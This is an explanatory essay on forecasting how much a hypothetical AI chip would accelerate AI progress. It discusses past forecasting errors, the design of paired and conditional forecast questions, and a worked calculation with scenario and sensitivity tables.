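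Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison, in which effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra's model implied. Algorithms were improving threefold a year, while she had expected 1.3-fold. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model, and she based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers.

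According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used a single value each for the price of compute and algorithmic progress. Ranges would have shown how much the model's forecast depended on those values.

The superforecasters have not done better on AI so far. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts had given them 24.6 percent. Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of many forecasts beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual. A forecaster should therefore start with the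 trend in price-performance and depart from it only for a specific reason.

### Three paired questions

Suppose the example chip ships in December 2029. These questions would separate its sales from its possible effects:

1. Adoption: will the chip account for at least 10 percent of world spending on AI chips in 2031, according to Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales? If the database has closed or leaves out the chip, the organisers divide the maker's reported sales by the best available estimate of the total. If the chip hasn't shipped, the answer is no.

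2. Pace: on what date will someone release a model that scores 230 on Epoch AI's capability index? If Epoch AI changes the scale, the organisers convert the threshold using models with scores on both versions.

3. Lag: how many months later will an open-weight model reach 230? A companion question uses a score of 205 and measures the wait until any model reaches it at a tenth of the first model's running cost.

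The best score was about 137 in September 2024. If it rises by 14 points a year, it will reach 230 in spring 2031, when the chip would have had more than a year to affect it. For open models, a sensible starting point for a forecast is their recent lag of six months, measured by estimated score.

The trend reaches 205 in August 2029, shortly before the chip ships. If the cost of running a model that achieves a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a tenfold drop takes 12 to 17 months. A 1.57-fold saving from the chip would shorten that to 10 to 14 months. If leading models first reach a score long after the launch, the starting price already includes the saving, so the chip doesn't make the tenfold drop any faster.

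We would learn little about the pace of AI progress from a yes on the adoption question. If the chip took exactly 10 percent of spending, the gain would be about two weeks under the central estimates in the calculation below. Companies might also buy it in place of the next Nvidia generation, or use it only to serve customers. Even if nobody bought it, a model could reach 230 early because of better algorithms.

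The pace question can't isolate the chip's effect either. Two months of progress is about 2.3 points, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a single model is often wider than that, such as 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3. Leading models are also released at irregular times, so one postponed release could hide the whole effect. The answer is more useful for checking the assumed trend.

Asking the same people several related questions also helps, because their answers may be inconsistent. The superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070, but Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with their inputs. They may have rejected the model, but two of their forecasts also contradict each other. The tournament defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15 percent above its previous peak. The same group gave that growth only a 3 percent chance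 by 2100, even though an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070.

### What conditional forecasts add

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. A forecaster might estimate the chance of a model scoring 230 by mid-2031 if the chip passes the 10 percent threshold, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates reflects more than the chip's effect, because companies adopt new chips most readily when they are already expanding, and expansion brings new capabilities sooner with or without the chip.

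In the following invented example, the chip has no effect at all.

| AI industry | Probability | Chance that the chip is adopted | Chance of 230 by mid-2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Slump | 50% | 20% | 40% |

If companies adopt the chip, there is probably a boom, and the chance of a score of 230 is 70 percent. If they don't adopt it, the chance is 53 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but the 17-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the boom.

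Forecasters can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for high and low spending on AI, using spending from the year before the chip ships. Later spending may have risen because the chip made compute cheaper, so holding it fixed would remove part of the effect they want to measure. A delay with an unrelated cause, such as a fire at a supplier, would be a better test because it would change the chip's supply without reflecting demand for AI.

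Conditional forecasts are also slow to score. If companies adopt a new chip, the organisers have to cancel every forecast that assumed they wouldn't, so the organisers need many conditional questions to find out which forecasters are good at them.

### The example chip's full calculation

All the steps for the example chip fit into four formulas:

$$L = \frac{G}{r^{T}}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/L}, \qquad M = 1 - s + sJ, \qquad t = 12\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\log M}{\log g}$$

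The advertised gain (*G*), the yearly improvement in ordinary chips (*r*) and the years until launch (*T*) together give the lead at launch (*L*). *J* is the gain on a whole job if a share *p* of its cost improves. *M* is the gain in compute for a developer that spends a share *s* of its chip budget on the new chip. The result, *t*, is the number of months gained, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand and *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute.

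| | Cautious | Central | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised gain | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Years until launch | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Yearly improvement in ordinary chips | 1.49× | 1.49× | 1.36× |
| Lead at launch | 2.0× | 3.0× | 4.0× |
| Share of the job's cost that improves | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain on the whole job | 1.3× | 2.15× | 2.5× |
| Share of chip budget | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Gain in compute at fixed spending | 1.03× | 1.57× | 2.1× |
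| Elasticity of demand | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 15× | 15× | 7.5× |
| Time gained | 4 to 5 days | 2.0 months | 5.6 months |

The cautious and favourable columns are scenarios, not the ends of a confidence interval. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range tried | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip budget | 5% to 100% | 0.2 to 3.4 |
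| Advertised gain | 5× to 20× | 0.8 to 3.1 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 50× to 5× | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Share of the job's cost that improves | 50% to 95% | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Years until launch | 5 to 3 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Yearly improvement in ordinary chips | 1.66× to 1.36× | 1.4 to 2.5 |

The share of the budget matters most. It depends on how many chips the maker can produce and who gets them, so a forecaster with only a week should probably study the maker's supply contracts before its speed tests. The growth rate matters less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates algorithmic progress at about 2.8- to 4-fold a year, and the answer stays between 1.8 and 2.1 months across that range.

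This assumes that the chip ships and can train large models. If a forecaster gives that a 50 percent chance, the expected gain is one month. The probability should be much lower for an optical processor, because nobody has yet trained a large language model on one.

### Common errors

- Counting a gain that is already in the trend. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute includes faster chips. If a new chip only keeps ordinary progress on schedule, as a typical Nvidia generation does, it adds nothing to a forecast that already assumes that growth.

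- Using figures for the chip alone. If the threefold lead applied to the whole job, the central estimate would be 3.1 months instead of 2.0.

- Ignoring the launch delay. Comparing the example chip with today's chips gives 3.7 months. If it also ships a year late, the correct answer falls to 1.3.

- Treating a level shift as a rate change. The chip multiplies compute by 1.57 once. A forecaster who assumes the same extra gain every year will predict a lead of ten months after five years, when the real lead would still be two.
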